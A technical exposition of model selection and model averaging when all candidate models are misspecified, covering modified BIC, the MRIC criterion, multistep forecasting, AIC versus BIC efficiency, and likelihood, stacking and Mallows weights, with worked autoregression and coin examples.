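Much remains unproved about choosing the number of components in a mixture model, which combines several densities of the same type, such as normal densities with different means. The usual expansions fail when there are too many components, because many parameter values then give the same density and J has no inverse.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, prove that if the data are independent and come from a mixture of the assumed type, a slightly larger penalty than BIC's finds the true number of components under much weaker conditions than earlier proofs needed. Multiplying BIC's penalty by (log n)^0.02 is enough. This factor stays below 1.1 until n reaches about 10⁵¹, so in practice the modified criterion is the same as BIC.

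If the truth is not such a mixture, AIC, BIC and any other criterion whose penalty becomes negligible relative to n will eventually select a number of components that minimizes the divergence. Several numbers may minimize it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the criterion will select the smallest of them. Penalties larger than √n do select the smallest. Nguyen and Nguyen know of no general proof that BIC does when the mixture model is wrong.

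They also find that, in a simple family of normal mixtures, a criterion like AIC keeps the worst-case error of the fitted density within a constant factor of the best achievable. For every criterion that finds the true number of components with probability approaching one, including BIC, this error exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows without limit.

The worst cases are near ties, in which an extra parameter is worth including but the evidence for it is too weak to overcome the penalty. If the coefficient in the regression of y on x is 0.07 instead of 0.05, with 1,000 observations, leaving x out increases expected log loss by 0.0024 nats per forecast. This is nearly five times the 0.0005 that estimating the coefficient adds. BIC leaves x out about two-thirds of the time, and AIC about a fifth of the time. With ten times as much data, BIC would almost always include x, but the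 same problem would arise with a smaller coefficient.

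## Theorems on forecast error: horizon and sample size

AIC is designed for one-step forecasts of a new, independent series. A different wrong model can be best when the forecast continues the same series or is for several periods ahead. Most theorems about these cases use expected squared error, not log score, to measure forecast accuracy.

### The best model depends on the horizon

Model A in the two-lag example predicts y(t) from y(t−1) alone. A forecaster can predict two periods ahead from one lag in two ways. An iterated forecast applies the one-step coefficient twice, which gives a two-step coefficient of 0.714² = 0.510. A direct forecast uses a regression of y(t+2) on y(t), whose pseudo-true coefficient is the second autocorrelation, 0.657. The last column of the table shows the error variance for a forecaster who uses both lags and knows their coefficients.

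| Steps ahead | Coefficient, iterated | Coefficient, direct | Error variance, iterated | Error variance, direct | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.657 | 1.323 | 1.275 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 0.364 | 0.543 | 1.654 | 1.582 | 1.553 |
| 5 | 0.186 | 0.397 | 1.990 | 1.890 | 1.876 |

In the true process, y(t) affects y(t+2) directly, with coefficient 0.3, as well as through y(t+1). Squaring 0.714 would be right without the direct effect, part of which the iterated forecast misses. The one-step fit can't correct this, because it depends only on the correlation between neighbouring values, and two series with the same first autocorrelation can have different second ones. A forecaster could set A's coefficient to √0.657 = 0.811, which would make the iterated two-step forecast as good as the direct one but raise the one-step error variance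 from 1.099 to 1.120. A wrong model can therefore have a different pseudo-true value for each horizon.

The ranking of models A and B also reverses with the horizon. Model B predicts y(t) from y(t−2), so its two-step forecast is direct. B is clearly worse than A one step ahead but better two steps ahead, with an error variance of 1.275 against 1.323 for iterated A. The ranking by log score reverses too, with two-step divergences of 0.040 nats for A and 0.010 for B. Part of A's two-step divergence arises because the iterated model overstates the error variance, implying 1.66 when the actual value is 1.32.

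Findley (1991), in *Convergence of Finite Multistep Predictors from Incorrect Models and Its Role in Model Selection*, proposes a separate test for each horizon. Each test works like Vuong's but uses squared errors at that horizon instead of log scores, and its standard error has to allow for correlation between nearby dates. Findley's proof treats the parameters of both models as known, so it leaves out estimation error.

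### Misfit and variability

Hsu, Ing and Tong (2019), in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series Models*, work out how much estimation error adds at any horizon. Their forecaster predicts y(t+h) from x(t), which may be a lag of y or some other variable:

y(t+h) = β·x(t) + ε(t)

Here β is the pseudo-true coefficient for horizon h, the one that minimises the expected squared error, and ε(t) is the error that remains in a forecast made at time t. The forecaster estimates β by least squares from n observations and then forecasts y(n+h). The expected squared error of that forecast is

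M + L/n + smaller terms

M is the average of ε(t)², or the misfit, and more data do not reduce it. L is the variability term, which comes from estimating β. With one predictor it is

L = ( E[x(t)²ε(t)²] + 2 × the sum, over s from 1 to h−1, of E[x(t)x(t+s)ε(t)ε(t+s)] ) / E[x(t)²]

With several predictors, the products of x become matrices, and L is the trace of the product of the inverse of E[x(t)x(t)′] and the matrix in the numerator.

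This formula was already known for correct autoregressions. Hsu and colleagues expected wrong models to need a correction, and write of their amazement that they do not. The reason is a cancellation. Let q(t) = x(t)ε(t). The estimation error in β is approximately the average of the q(t) divided by E[x(t)²], and the forecast error is ε(n) minus that estimation error times x(n). Squaring the forecast error gives three parts:

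1. The square of ε(n), which averages M.
2. The square of the estimation error times x(n). It depends on the variance of a sum of q's, and so on the covariances between q's at every gap.
3. Minus twice the product of q(n) and the estimation error. The last forecast in the regression starts at date n−h, so this part contains only covariances at gaps of h or more.

The covariances of q at gaps of h or more enter the second part with a plus sign and the third with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the variance of q and its covariances at gaps below h, which together make up L. If the model is correct, the covariances at the longer gaps are all zero to begin with.

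For model A at one step, the variance of q contributes 1.10 and the covariances across dates contribute 0.94. Both terms count when a forecaster applies the estimated coefficient to an independent replicate, a new series from the same process. Their total, 2.04, is the sandwich variance of 0.910 times the variance of the series, 2.244. Only the 1.10 counts when the forecaster continues the original series. When recent q's have been mostly positive, the estimated coefficient is above 0.714. The next q is then likely to be positive too, because the q's are on balance positively correlated over time, so the higher coefficient improves the next forecast. With 100 observations, the expected squared error is 1.110 on the same series and 1.119 on a replicate.

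The model's own variance formula, which ignores the covariances across dates, is therefore correct for the next one-step forecast. The sandwich variance is nearly twice as large as it should be for that forecast, though it is still correct for the coefficient itself.

If the data are normal, the one-step L is the number of predictors times M. This weakens the counterexample to parsimony in which a model with one useless lag forecasts an independent replicate worse than a model with two. If the series is normal with variance 1, the variability terms for forecasting its next value are 1 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. The smaller model then forecasts better, and BIC correctly selects it.

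Ing (2007), in *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, calls the two tasks same-realization and independent-realization prediction. Much of the older theory covers only independent-realization prediction, because the analysis is easier when the estimation data are independent of the value being forecast.

### What direct fitting costs

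Direct fitting is less accurate than iterating when the model is correct. For the correct model with both lags, iterated and direct two-step forecasts have the same misfit, 1.25. The variability term is 3.00 for the direct forecast, by the formula above, and 2.09 for the iterated one, which uses the true relation between the one-step and two-step coefficients. With 100 observations, this difference adds 0.009, or less than 1%, to the direct forecast's expected squared error.

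For a direct forecast from lag 1 alone, L is 1.99. About 0.71 of this arises because neighbouring two-step errors share a period. Direct fitting lowers the misfit by 0.048 compared with iterating model A. So with more than about 41 observations, the direct forecast would have the smaller expected error even if the iterated one had no sampling error.

The choice between direct fitting and iterating is closer when the omitted lag matters less. Suppose the coefficient on the second lag is a small number c instead of 0.3. Fitting lag 1 directly then lowers the two-step misfit, relative to iterating, by an amount proportional to c², but raises the estimation error by the same constant of proportionality divided by n. Direct fitting therefore forecasts better two steps ahead when c is larger than about 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 observations. But adding the second lag to the model becomes worthwhile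 at roughly the same size of c, and it improves the one-step forecasts too. Direct fitting is most useful when a forecaster suspects that the model omits something but doesn't know what.

### A criterion that allows for wrong models

A forecaster could estimate M and L and choose the model with the smallest M + L/n. This works when one model has a clearly smaller misfit. But when non-nested models tie, noise in the estimates of M would determine the choice, as it does with AIC and BIC.

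Hsu and colleagues therefore give L more weight. Their misspecification-resistant information criterion (MRIC) is

MRIC = M̂ + (C(n)/n) × L̂

where M̂ is the average squared residual of the h-step regression, and L̂ replaces the expectations in L with sample averages. The factor C(n) must grow faster than √n and more slowly than n. The forecaster computes the criterion separately for each horizon and may end up with a different model at each.

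The proof uses the facts that M̂ differs from M by an amount of order 1/√n and that L̂ converges to L. Because C(n)/n goes to zero, the penalty eventually becomes smaller than any difference in misfit, so the criterion selects a model with the smallest M. If several models tie for the smallest M, their penalties differ by C(n)/n times the difference in L. This difference in penalties shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so it eventually exceeds the noise in M̂, and the criterion selects the tied model with the smallest L. If the tied models are nested, any C(n) that grows without limit is enough, for the same reason as in an identical tie.

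In one of the paper's examples, such ties depend on the horizon. The outcome is y(t+1) = z(t) + w(t) + noise, where z depends on its own last value and w on its own last two. Both have variance 1 and the same first autocorrelation. One candidate model forecasts y from z alone, and the other from w alone. Two steps ahead, their misfits are equal. Three steps ahead, w is the better predictor in all four versions of the example, because its second autocorrelation is larger in absolute value. In the two-step tie, the variability term favours z in two versions and w in the other two. AIC and BIC penalise the models equally because each has a single coefficient, so in a tie they choose more or less at random. In the paper's simulations with 200 observations, MRIC selected the better two-step model in 67% to 96% of samples, depending on the version.

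The better choice reduces the expected squared error very little, though. The largest difference in L among the four versions is 1.89, which changes the expected squared error by 0.009 with 200 observations. The misfit is about 3.0, so the gain is about 0.3%.

The heavy penalty also has a drawback when there is no tie, because it can delay the choice of the better model. At one step, model A has a misfit of 1.099 and a variability term of 1.10, while the correct two-lag model has a misfit of 1.000 and a variability term of 2.00. The correct model therefore has the smaller expected error from about 10 observations. With C(n) = n^0.6, which Hsu and colleagues use in their simulations of linear models, MRIC favours it on average only from about 250 observations. With n^0.8, which they use for nonlinear models, it would take about 63,000. The theorem allows both rates, so it gives little help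 in choosing one. A forecaster can tune the rate on past forecasts, as Hsu and colleagues do with real data, but the tuning adds noise.

*Model Selection and the Vectorial Misspecification-Resistant Information Criterion in Multivariate Time Series* (Díaz Rubio, 2022) extends the criterion to forecasts of several series at once. Hsu and colleagues themselves extend the original criterion to smooth nonlinear models and to lists with more candidate variables than observations. For those lists, a separate procedure first picks a few variables from each.

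### A fixed list of candidates

For a fixed list of models, Hsu and colleagues call a criterion asymptotically efficient if the probability that it selects the best forecasting model approaches one. The best model is the one with the smallest L among those with the smallest M. They report that MRIC has this property and that AIC and BIC do not. AIC and BIC fail only when models tie for the smallest M.

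If the list includes the correct model, however, every rival that fits equally well contains that model, so models tie only when their best-fitting versions are identical. BIC's penalty reliably breaks these ties, but AIC's does not. Kengne (2022) proves this in *Some asymptotic results for time series model selection* for a wide class of time series, including series of counts.

In that setting BIC also gives better forecasts than AIC in large samples. Bardet, Kare and Kengne (2021), in *Efficient and Consistent Data-Driven Model Selection for Time Series*, prove that consistent criteria outperform AIC for a wide class of models that includes autoregressions and GARCH models of volatility. They measure loss by an expected normal log-likelihood. Estimating the correct model unavoidably adds loss of order 1/n. The redundant parameters that AIC keeps in some samples add further loss of the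 same order, so AIC's relative disadvantage does not disappear as the sample grows.

### A list that grows with the sample

For many series, no list of candidates contains a correct finite model. For example, suppose y(t) = e(t) + 0.8e(t−1), where the e's are independent with variance 1. This process has infinitely many lags when written as an autoregression. A forecaster can add candidates with more lags as the sample size n grows. The best candidates then approximate the process more closely, although all of them are still wrong.

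In this setting, theorists compare a criterion with the best choice available at each sample size. Let σ² be the error variance of a forecaster who knows the whole process, and define the excess error of a fitted model as its expected squared error minus σ². A criterion is asymptotically efficient if

(excess error of the model it selects) / (smallest excess error on the list)

has a limit of one. This is a demanding standard, because both excess errors go to zero.

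Ritei Shibata proved in 1981 that AIC meets this standard in regressions with infinitely many relevant variables, as Hsu and colleagues recount. Ing and Ching-Zong Wei later extended the result to autoregressions that forecast the same series they are fitted to, provided the true number of lags is infinite. BIC does not meet the standard.

Ing's formulas show why. With k lags, the excess error is approximately

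kσ²/n + (extra misfit from stopping at k lags)

Estimating each lag's coefficient adds σ²/n to the expected squared forecast error. A criterion with penalty c per parameter selects lags as if each added (c − 1)σ²/n, because one unit of the penalty only offsets the lag's spurious improvement of the fit. AIC has c = 2, so it uses exactly the right value. BIC with 1,000 observations has c = 6.9, so it overstates the added error nearly sixfold and stops adding lags too early.

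In the example with 1,000 observations, the best number of lags is 10, which AIC targets, and the excess error is 0.0127. BIC targets 7 lags, with an excess error of 0.0174. That excess is 37% higher, but total squared error differs by about half a per cent (1.0127 against 1.0174). The same formulas imply that BIC's excess error rises towards roughly twice the minimum as n grows.

Efficiency also depends on how fast the lag coefficients decay. Ing shows that the Hannan-Quinn criterion, whose penalty grows like log log n, is efficient when the coefficients decay exponentially, as they do here, but not when they decay more slowly, as a power of the lag. AIC is efficient in both cases.

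A forecaster seldom knows whether the true number of lags is finite, which would favour BIC, or infinite, which would favour AIC. Ing proposes applying a criterion like BIC to an early part of the series, for instance the first 145 of 1,000 observations, and again to the whole series. If it selects the same number of lags both times, the forecaster keeps that number, and otherwise uses AIC. The two selections eventually agree if the true number is finite, but eventually differ if it is infinite, because the selected number then keeps rising with the sample. Ing proves that this rule is efficient when the number of lags is finite and when the coefficients fade in either of the two ways.

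| Candidate list | Goal | AIC | BIC | MRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, includes the correct model | Select the smallest correct model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed, all wrong | Select the best forecasting model, even in ties | No | No | Yes |
| Growing, all wrong | Match the smallest excess error | Yes | No | No result |

Hsu and colleagues consider the fixed list more realistic, and it surely is for someone comparing five models of inflation. The growing list seems a fair description of choosing the number of lags in a long series, and the argument for AIC is strong in that case.

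### What the theorems assume

All of these results require a stationary or nearly stationary series. Hsu and colleagues also assume that the covariance between values of q(t) at two dates shrinks faster than one over the gap between the dates. Their conditions allow some long-memory series, but require the predictors to have finite tenth moments and the errors finite sixth moments, which daily financial returns may well not have. Ing assumes that the noise has finite moments of every order and that the longest candidate has fewer than about √n lags. Models that switch abruptly between regimes need a different formula for L, because estimating the switching point adds further error.

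If the mean of a series shifts, both the pseudo-true value and the average misfit over the sample may be poor guides to the next observation, and a better penalty does not correct this.

Squared error depends only on the mean of a forecast density, so two models with the same mean forecasts but different spreads have the same values of M and L. A forecaster who has to publish a density can use MRIC to choose the model for the mean, but needs the log score or another proper score to choose the rest of the density.

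## Theorems on weighting models

Each criterion above selects a single model. A forecaster can instead average the forecasts of all the candidates, giving each model a weight. If the weights are based on each model's own likelihood, one model usually ends up with nearly all the weight as data accumulate. Weights chosen to make the combined forecast accurate often stay spread over several models, and the combined forecast can be better than the best candidate's when every candidate is wrong.

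### Weights from likelihoods

AIC and BIC weights use the formula

w(m) = exp(−IC(m)/2) / (sum of exp(−IC(j)/2) over all candidates j)

where IC(m) is model m's AIC or BIC. Halving the criterion and changing its sign turns it back into a penalised log-likelihood, so the ratio of two weights is a likelihood ratio adjusted for the number of parameters. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, trace the AIC version to a proposal Akaike made in 1978.

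A Bayesian instead weights models by their posterior probabilities. Each is the model's prior probability times its marginal likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates. BIC approximates minus twice the log marginal likelihood, so with equal prior probabilities the BIC weights approximate the posterior ones. The ratio between the BIC odds and the posterior odds does not grow with the sample, but it can be large. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is probably between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is already almost flat over that range. Raising the standard deviation to 100 changes the model's forecasts very little but divides its posterior probability by about 10. In the two-lag example, where A forecasts from lag 1 and B from lag 2, it takes about 31 observations on average to change the odds between the models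 by that much.

To see what happens to the weights as n grows, write the log of the ratio for A and B as

log( w(B)/w(A) ) = −(A's lead in log-likelihood) − ½ c(n) × (B's parameters minus A's)

where c(n) is again the penalty per parameter. If A is the unique best model, its average lead of about nΔ eventually outgrows both the random fluctuations and the penalty, as it does when a criterion selects a single model. The weight on B then shrinks roughly like exp(−nΔ), and the same argument applies to every other inferior candidate.

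A and B have the same number of parameters, so each model's AIC weight equals its BIC weight. The gap Δ is 0.0742 nats. The last column below uses a normal approximation for A's lead, which is rough at 20 observations.

| Observations | A's average lead (nats) | Weight on B at that lead | Average weight on B over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 0.0006 | 0.12 |
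| 400 | 29.7 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 |

The last two columns differ because the lead varies widely from sample to sample. At 100 observations, B still gets more than half the weight in about 11% of samples, so a single weight of 0.0006 greatly overstates how decisive the evidence usually is.

*CBMA* (2025), a paper on prediction sets, notes that the posterior weight on the closest model approaches one when the true model is not a candidate. This requires a unique closest model. Hong and Preston show that if one model is uniquely best, the Bayesian average forecast and the forecast from that model alone differ by less than order 1/√n, so averaging makes no difference in large samples.

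They prove the same for identical ties between nested models if the larger model has at least two redundant parameters. That condition seems stricter than necessary. With one redundant parameter, the weight on the larger model shrinks like 1/√n, and so does the difference between the two forecasts, so their product is of order 1/n.

Hong and Preston were puzzled that averages so often beat single models in practice, since their theorem implies that a Bayesian average soon puts nearly all its weight on one model. They suggest that the candidates may be nearly tied. For nested models, a near tie requires the larger model to improve the fit just enough to offset its penalty for extra parameters. Suppose y = βx + e, where x and e are independent N(0, 1) variables, and only one of two models includes x. With 1,000 observations, the improvement in fit offsets the penalty when β is about 0.083.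 The BIC weight on the model with x is then 0.11 if the estimate is one standard error below β and 0.96 if it is one standard error above. Near ties can therefore keep both weights well away from zero, but the weights can still vary widely from sample to sample.

### What survives of a theorem on weights

Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, give the most detailed results on how fast AIC and BIC weights converge when every model may be wrong. They study linear regressions on stationary data, and need the weights to settle down because they build prediction intervals from the past errors of the averaged forecast. In the notation used here, their main text gives the difference between a model's criterion and the best model's as

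nΔ + c(n) × (difference in parameter counts) + a bounded remainder

They define Δ through the expected negative log density, as this account does. From this they conclude that:

- if one model is uniquely best, its weight approaches one, and each other weight is at most of order exp(−nΔ/2);
- if several models tie, the BIC weights concentrate on the tied model with the fewest parameters, and a tied model with d more parameters has a weight of order n^(−d/2);
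- if several models tie, the AIC weights on the tied models add up to one in the limit, but their shares may remain random.

The formula for the difference has two errors. One is that the leading term should be 2nΔ, because an information criterion starts from minus twice the log-likelihood. In a regression with normal errors, this term is n times the log of the error variance. For A and B with 100 observations, the difference averages 100 × log(1.275/1.099), or 14.8, which is 2nΔ. The paper's formula gives 7.4, which would put B's typical weight at 0.024 instead of 0.0006.

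The remainder is also bounded only if the two best densities are the same. Otherwise it fluctuates by an amount of order √n.

The conclusion about a unique best model still holds after both corrections. The weight on an inferior model is about exp(−nΔ), multiplied by a random factor whose log is of order √n. The paper's stated rate of exp(−nΔ/2) is correct as an upper bound, because the additional factor of exp(−nΔ/2) in the actual weight eventually outweighs the random factor and any advantage from BIC's penalty. If the remainder were bounded, the bound could be sharpened to exp(−nΔ), but the fluctuations prevent this.

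The conclusion about BIC in a tie holds only for identical ties, where BIC's penalty eventually determines the weights. In a distinct tie, the fluctuations in the log-likelihood difference outgrow the penalty. One model still gets nearly all the BIC weight, but in large samples it is the larger model about half the time.

The smallest tied model must also be unique. Suppose the series has no dependence, so that A and B both have a pseudo-true coefficient of zero. Their best densities are identical and they have the same number of parameters, so BIC cannot separate them. The weight on B then stays random however long the series is, and is between 0.1 and 0.9 in about 95% of samples.

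The AIC result still holds, but with a different meaning of "random". The shares vary within a moderate range in an identical tie, while in a distinct tie each share goes to nearly zero or nearly one, and which of the two is random.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *On the asymptotic distribution of model averaging based on information criterion*, prove a related result for independent data when one of the candidates is correct. The BIC weight on the true model converges to one, while the AIC weights converge to a random split among the true model and the larger models that contain it. An averaged parameter estimate therefore has a normal distribution in large samples with BIC weights, but generally not with AIC weights.

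The case of a single redundant parameter shows how large the random share is. If estimating the parameter raises the log-likelihood by X/2, the AIC weight on the larger model is 1/(1 + exp(1 − X/2)). Because X cannot be negative, this weight is never below about 0.27. The table gives median weights on the larger model. In one case the models are wrong and the score variance K is five times the expected curvature J, as with the exponential model of Weibull data.

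| K/J | AIC weight, any large n | BIC weight, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

These shares have little effect on forecasts, because the two fitted densities approach each other. A distinct tie is more serious, because the forecasts stay different. Qu and colleagues say that their interval theorem's conditions on the weights hold except when models tie and the forecaster uses AIC weights, but BIC weights also fail to settle in a distinct tie. The intervals may well keep their coverage, since in any one large sample almost all the weight is on one model and the intervals are based on that model's errors, but the proof as stated does not cover this case.

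### A fair coin and two wrong models

Suppose a coin is fair. One model gives heads a probability of 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and neither has any parameters to estimate. Each has a divergence of 0.223 nats per toss, so this is a distinct tie. A pool that weights the two models equally gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its divergence is zero.

A Bayesian who starts with equal prior probabilities does not find this pool. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 model by four, and each tail divides them by four, so the odds are

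4^(heads − tails)

After 100 tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. At one standard deviation (55 or 45 heads), the odds are about a million to one, and they are at least that extreme, in favor of one model or the other, in 37% of samples. The median is about 4,000 to one, which is still overwhelming for two equally wrong models. In 76% of samples, one of the two has a posterior probability above 99%, and chance alone determines which. More data make this worse, because the standard deviation of the log odds grows like √n.

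The posterior behaves this way because it averages the models' probabilities for the whole sequence of tosses. If f₁ and f₂ are the models' probabilities for each outcome, the Bayesian average for the sequence is

½ × (product of the f₁'s) + ½ × (product of the f₂'s)

This would be right if someone had picked one of the two models at the start and used it for every toss. The pool instead multiplies ½f₁ + ½f₂ across the tosses, as if someone picked a model again for each toss. With 55 heads, the total log score is −69.3 for the pool, −84.7 for the 0.8 model, and −85.4 for the Bayesian average.

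A guarantee about its log score partly justifies the Bayesian average. The average's probability for the whole sequence is at least the best model's probability times that model's prior. With M candidates and equal priors, its total log score is therefore at most log M below the best candidate's, whatever the data. For two models, that is about 0.7 nats in total, over any number of tosses. This helps a forecaster who wants to do about as well as the best single model without knowing which it is. But the guarantee compares the average only with single models, and here the best combination of the two models is far better than either.

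If the list also includes a third candidate with a 0.5 probability of heads, the posterior concentrates on it. After 100 tosses, its expected log-likelihood is 22.3 nats higher than that of each other model. Yao and colleagues say that the ideal solution is a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, although building one often takes too much effort. In this example, a model with an unknown probability of heads would contain all three candidates.

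Yao and colleagues also propose Pseudo-BMA+, a repair for AIC-type weights that takes less computation. It replaces the marginal likelihood with the total log score from leave-one-out forecasts, and uses a Bayesian bootstrap to allow for uncertainty about future data. The bootstrap repeatedly gives the observations random weights, computes a set of model weights each time, and averages the results. For the coin, this makes the weights less extreme, but they remain just as arbitrary. The weight on the 0.8 model is approximately the normal cumulative probability at (heads − tails)/√n, so in large samples it is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. For A and B with 100 observations and an average lead, B's weight rises from 0.0006 to about 0.14. If the gap is positive, the worse model's weight still goes to zero as the sample grows. Yao and colleagues recommend choosing the weights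 by the pool's log score where computing time allows.

### Choosing weights by the pool's log score

In a log-score pool, the forecaster chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and maximise the average of

log( w(1)·f₁(y) + w(2)·f₂(y) + … )

over past outcomes. Yao and colleagues credit John Geweke and Gianni Amisano with this approach for time series, in papers from 2011 and 2012. To avoid favouring models that overfit, each density should come from a forecast that did not use the outcome it is scored on. In a time series, a one-step forecast from earlier data meets this requirement.

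For data without a time order, Yao and colleagues use leave-one-out forecasts and call the method stacking of predictive distributions. Stacking originally combined point forecasts by minimising squared error. Yao and colleagues extend it to any proper score, though they prefer the log score because it is strictly proper and local. They report that, under mild conditions, the average leave-one-out score of a pool with given weights converges to its expected score on new data. The weights that score best in the sample should therefore approach those that score best on new data.

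The maximisation is easy because the objective is concave. At each outcome the pool's density is linear in the weights, the log of a linear function is concave, and so is an average of concave functions. With two models and weight v on the second, the second derivative of the log is

−( (f₂ − f₁) / pool density )²

which is never positive. Any local maximum is therefore a global one. The best weights are unique unless the candidates overlap in a way that lets different weights give the same pool. With coin models of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for instance, any equal weights on the outer two give a fair coin. In that case the estimated weights may wander, but the forecast does not.

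The best pool can give positive weight to several models because the expected log score need not be highest when one model has all the weight. As with A and B earlier, moving a little weight from the best model to a worse model m raises the expected log score if f(m)/f(best) averages more than one under the true distribution. If the best model is correct, this average cannot exceed one, so moving weight away from it cannot raise the score. At the best pool, f(m) divided by the pool's density averages exactly one for every model with positive weight and at most one for the rest.

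For the two coin models, the average ratio is ½ × 4 + ½ × ¼, or 2.125, so putting all the weight on one model cannot be best. The estimated weight on the 0.8 model is (h − 0.2)/0.6, where h is the observed share of heads, when h is between 0.2 and 0.8. With 100 tosses, this weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.083. The pool then loses about 0.005 nats per toss because of estimation error, while either model alone loses 0.223.

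For A and B, numerical integration gives a best weight of about 0.29 on B. The pool's divergence is then 0.027 nats, compared with 0.047 for A alone. The AIC, BIC and posterior weights on B approach zero as the sample grows, so a forecaster who uses them loses this improvement.

Pool weights depend on what each model adds to the others, so they should not be read as probabilities that the models are correct, or even as a ranking of the models. If the list contains B twice, the best pool is unchanged and the two copies share B's weight. In contrast, with equal priors and 20 observations, at A's average lead, a second copy of B raises B's combined posterior probability from 0.18 to 0.31.

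### Weights for point forecasts

For squared error, the forecaster averages the models' point forecasts instead of their densities. If V(A) and V(B) are the error variances, C is the covariance of the two errors, and v is the weight on B, the combined forecast has error variance

(1 − v)²·V(A) + v²·V(B) + 2v(1 − v)·C

At v = 0 the slope is 2(C − V(A)), so giving B some weight lowers the error variance whenever C is smaller than V(A). In the two-lag example, V(A) = 1.099, V(B) = 1.275 and C = 0.882. The best weights are 0.64 on A and 0.36 on B, which reduce the error variance to 1.022. The mixture has coefficients of 0.46 on the first lag and 0.23 on the second, fairly close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.3.

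Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, estimates such weights by minimising a criterion named after Colin Mallows:

(sum of squared errors of the averaged fit) + 2σ̂² × (sum of w(m) × p(m))

Here p(m) is the number of coefficients in model m, and σ̂² is an estimate of the error variance, usually from the largest model. The second term corrects for overfitting in the same way as AIC's penalty. Hansen proves that these weights are asymptotically optimal, meaning that their squared error approaches the lowest achievable among averages whose weights lie on a grid. The theorem is for independent data, but Qu and colleagues report that later work extends it to series with infinitely many lags.

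Hansen and Jeffrey Racine proposed jackknife weights in 2012. These weights minimise the squared error of leave-one-out forecasts, so they need no penalty and allow the error variance to differ between observations. The main proof is for independent data, and the extensions cover only some kinds of time series. The method is close to the original form of stacking.

In *Model Averaging Based on Kullback-Leibler Distance*, Zhang, Zou and Carroll choose weights by KL divergence, assuming normal errors with constant variance. They find that, for least squares estimates, the weighted average has the same large-sample properties as Hansen's. This is unsurprising because the divergence between two normal densities with the same variance is proportional to the squared difference in their means. Their method averages the models' means within one normal density rather than pooling the models' densities.

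Qu and colleagues claim that if a single model has the smallest population risk, the Mallows weights concentrate on it, with an error of order 1/√n. Models A and B are a counterexample. A is uniquely best by both squared error and KL divergence. Each model has one coefficient, so the Mallows penalty does not depend on the weights. The average squared error of the combination converges to the formula above, which is smallest at weights of 0.64 and 0.36, so the Mallows weights converge to those values rather than to 1 and 0.

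The claim holds when A's forecast is the best linear one given the predictors of both models. A's error is then uncorrelated with both forecasts, so C equals V(A) and the best weight on B is zero. A meets this condition when it is correct or when B is nested in it. If both models are wrong and neither is nested in the other, A would meet it only by coincidence.

The result stated in the paper's discussion of jackknife weights still holds. If the population loss of the combination has a unique minimum, which may be a single model or a mixture, the weights converge to it at a rate of 1/√n. Qu and colleagues also give this result for Mallows weights, but only when several models tie in KL divergence, a condition the result doesn't need.

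Even when Mallows weights concentrate on one model, they do so much more slowly than AIC weights. If the small model is nested in the large one and omits a single useful predictor, the small model's Mallows weight is σ̂² divided by the increase in the sum of squared errors from omitting it, capped at one. For model A against the correct two-lag model with 100 observations, this weight is typically about 0.1, and it shrinks like 1/n. If the omitted predictor is useless, the weight stays random however large the sample is. In large samples with homoscedastic, independent errors, it equals one in 68% of samples and is smaller in the rest.

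### Averaging densities or averaging means

In 1984, Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan proposed regressing the outcome on the models' point forecasts and using the coefficients as weights, without requiring them to be positive or to sum to one. Qu and colleagues show that these weights converge at a rate of 1/√n if the forecasts are not collinear in the limit. For A and B, the limiting weights are 0.70 and 0.46. Multiplying each weight by its model's coefficient gives 0.5 and 0.3, so this combination of two wrong models recovers the correct one exactly. Weights that must sum to one cannot do this, because the best weights sum to 1.16. If the no-lag model, whose forecast is always zero, is added to A and B, the weights can sum to one and still recover the correct model, with about −0.16 on the no-lag model. If negative weights are also ruled out, the no-lag model gets no weight, because it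 would pull a forecast that already responds too little to the lags closer to zero.

The table gives each method's large-sample limits. The divergences in the last two rows are for a normal density centred on the combined forecast, with its variance fitted afterwards. Those in the other rows are for the pool of the models' own densities.

| Weighting method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error variance of the mean | Divergence (nats) |
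|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, BIC or posterior | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.047 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.035 | 0.034 |
| Best log-score pool | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.025 | 0.027 |
| Mallows or jackknife | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.022 | 0.011 |
| Unrestricted regression | 0.70 | 0.46 | 1.000 | 0 |

The best pool has a larger divergence than the normal density with Mallows weights, although their means are almost equally accurate, because the pool is too wide. Its variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance due to their disagreement, about 1.27 in total, but the error variance of its mean is only 1.025. A and B each have the right spread for the lag they use, but a combined forecast uses more information than either and should have a smaller variance. Averaging the means and then fitting a new variance corrects this. The correction works so well here because the true density is normal.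 If the candidates differ because the outcome comes from several distinct regimes, a pool's mixed shape may be closer to the truth than any normal density.

The best weights also depend on the horizon. A should get the larger share one step ahead, but B should get all the weight two steps ahead, because at that horizon A's iterated forecast and B's forecast both use only the latest value, and B has the best coefficient on it. Forecasters who estimate weights from one-step forecasts and use them for longer horizons may well do worse than if they had used equal weights.

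### What estimated weights cost

The limits in the table don't include the extra expected loss from estimating the weights, which is easy to approximate for a log-score pool. The second derivative given earlier is minus the square of the first derivative, so the expected curvature J equals the average squared gradient even though every model is wrong. If we treat the models' own parameters as known, each freely estimated weight therefore adds about 1/(2n) nats to the expected loss of the next forecast.

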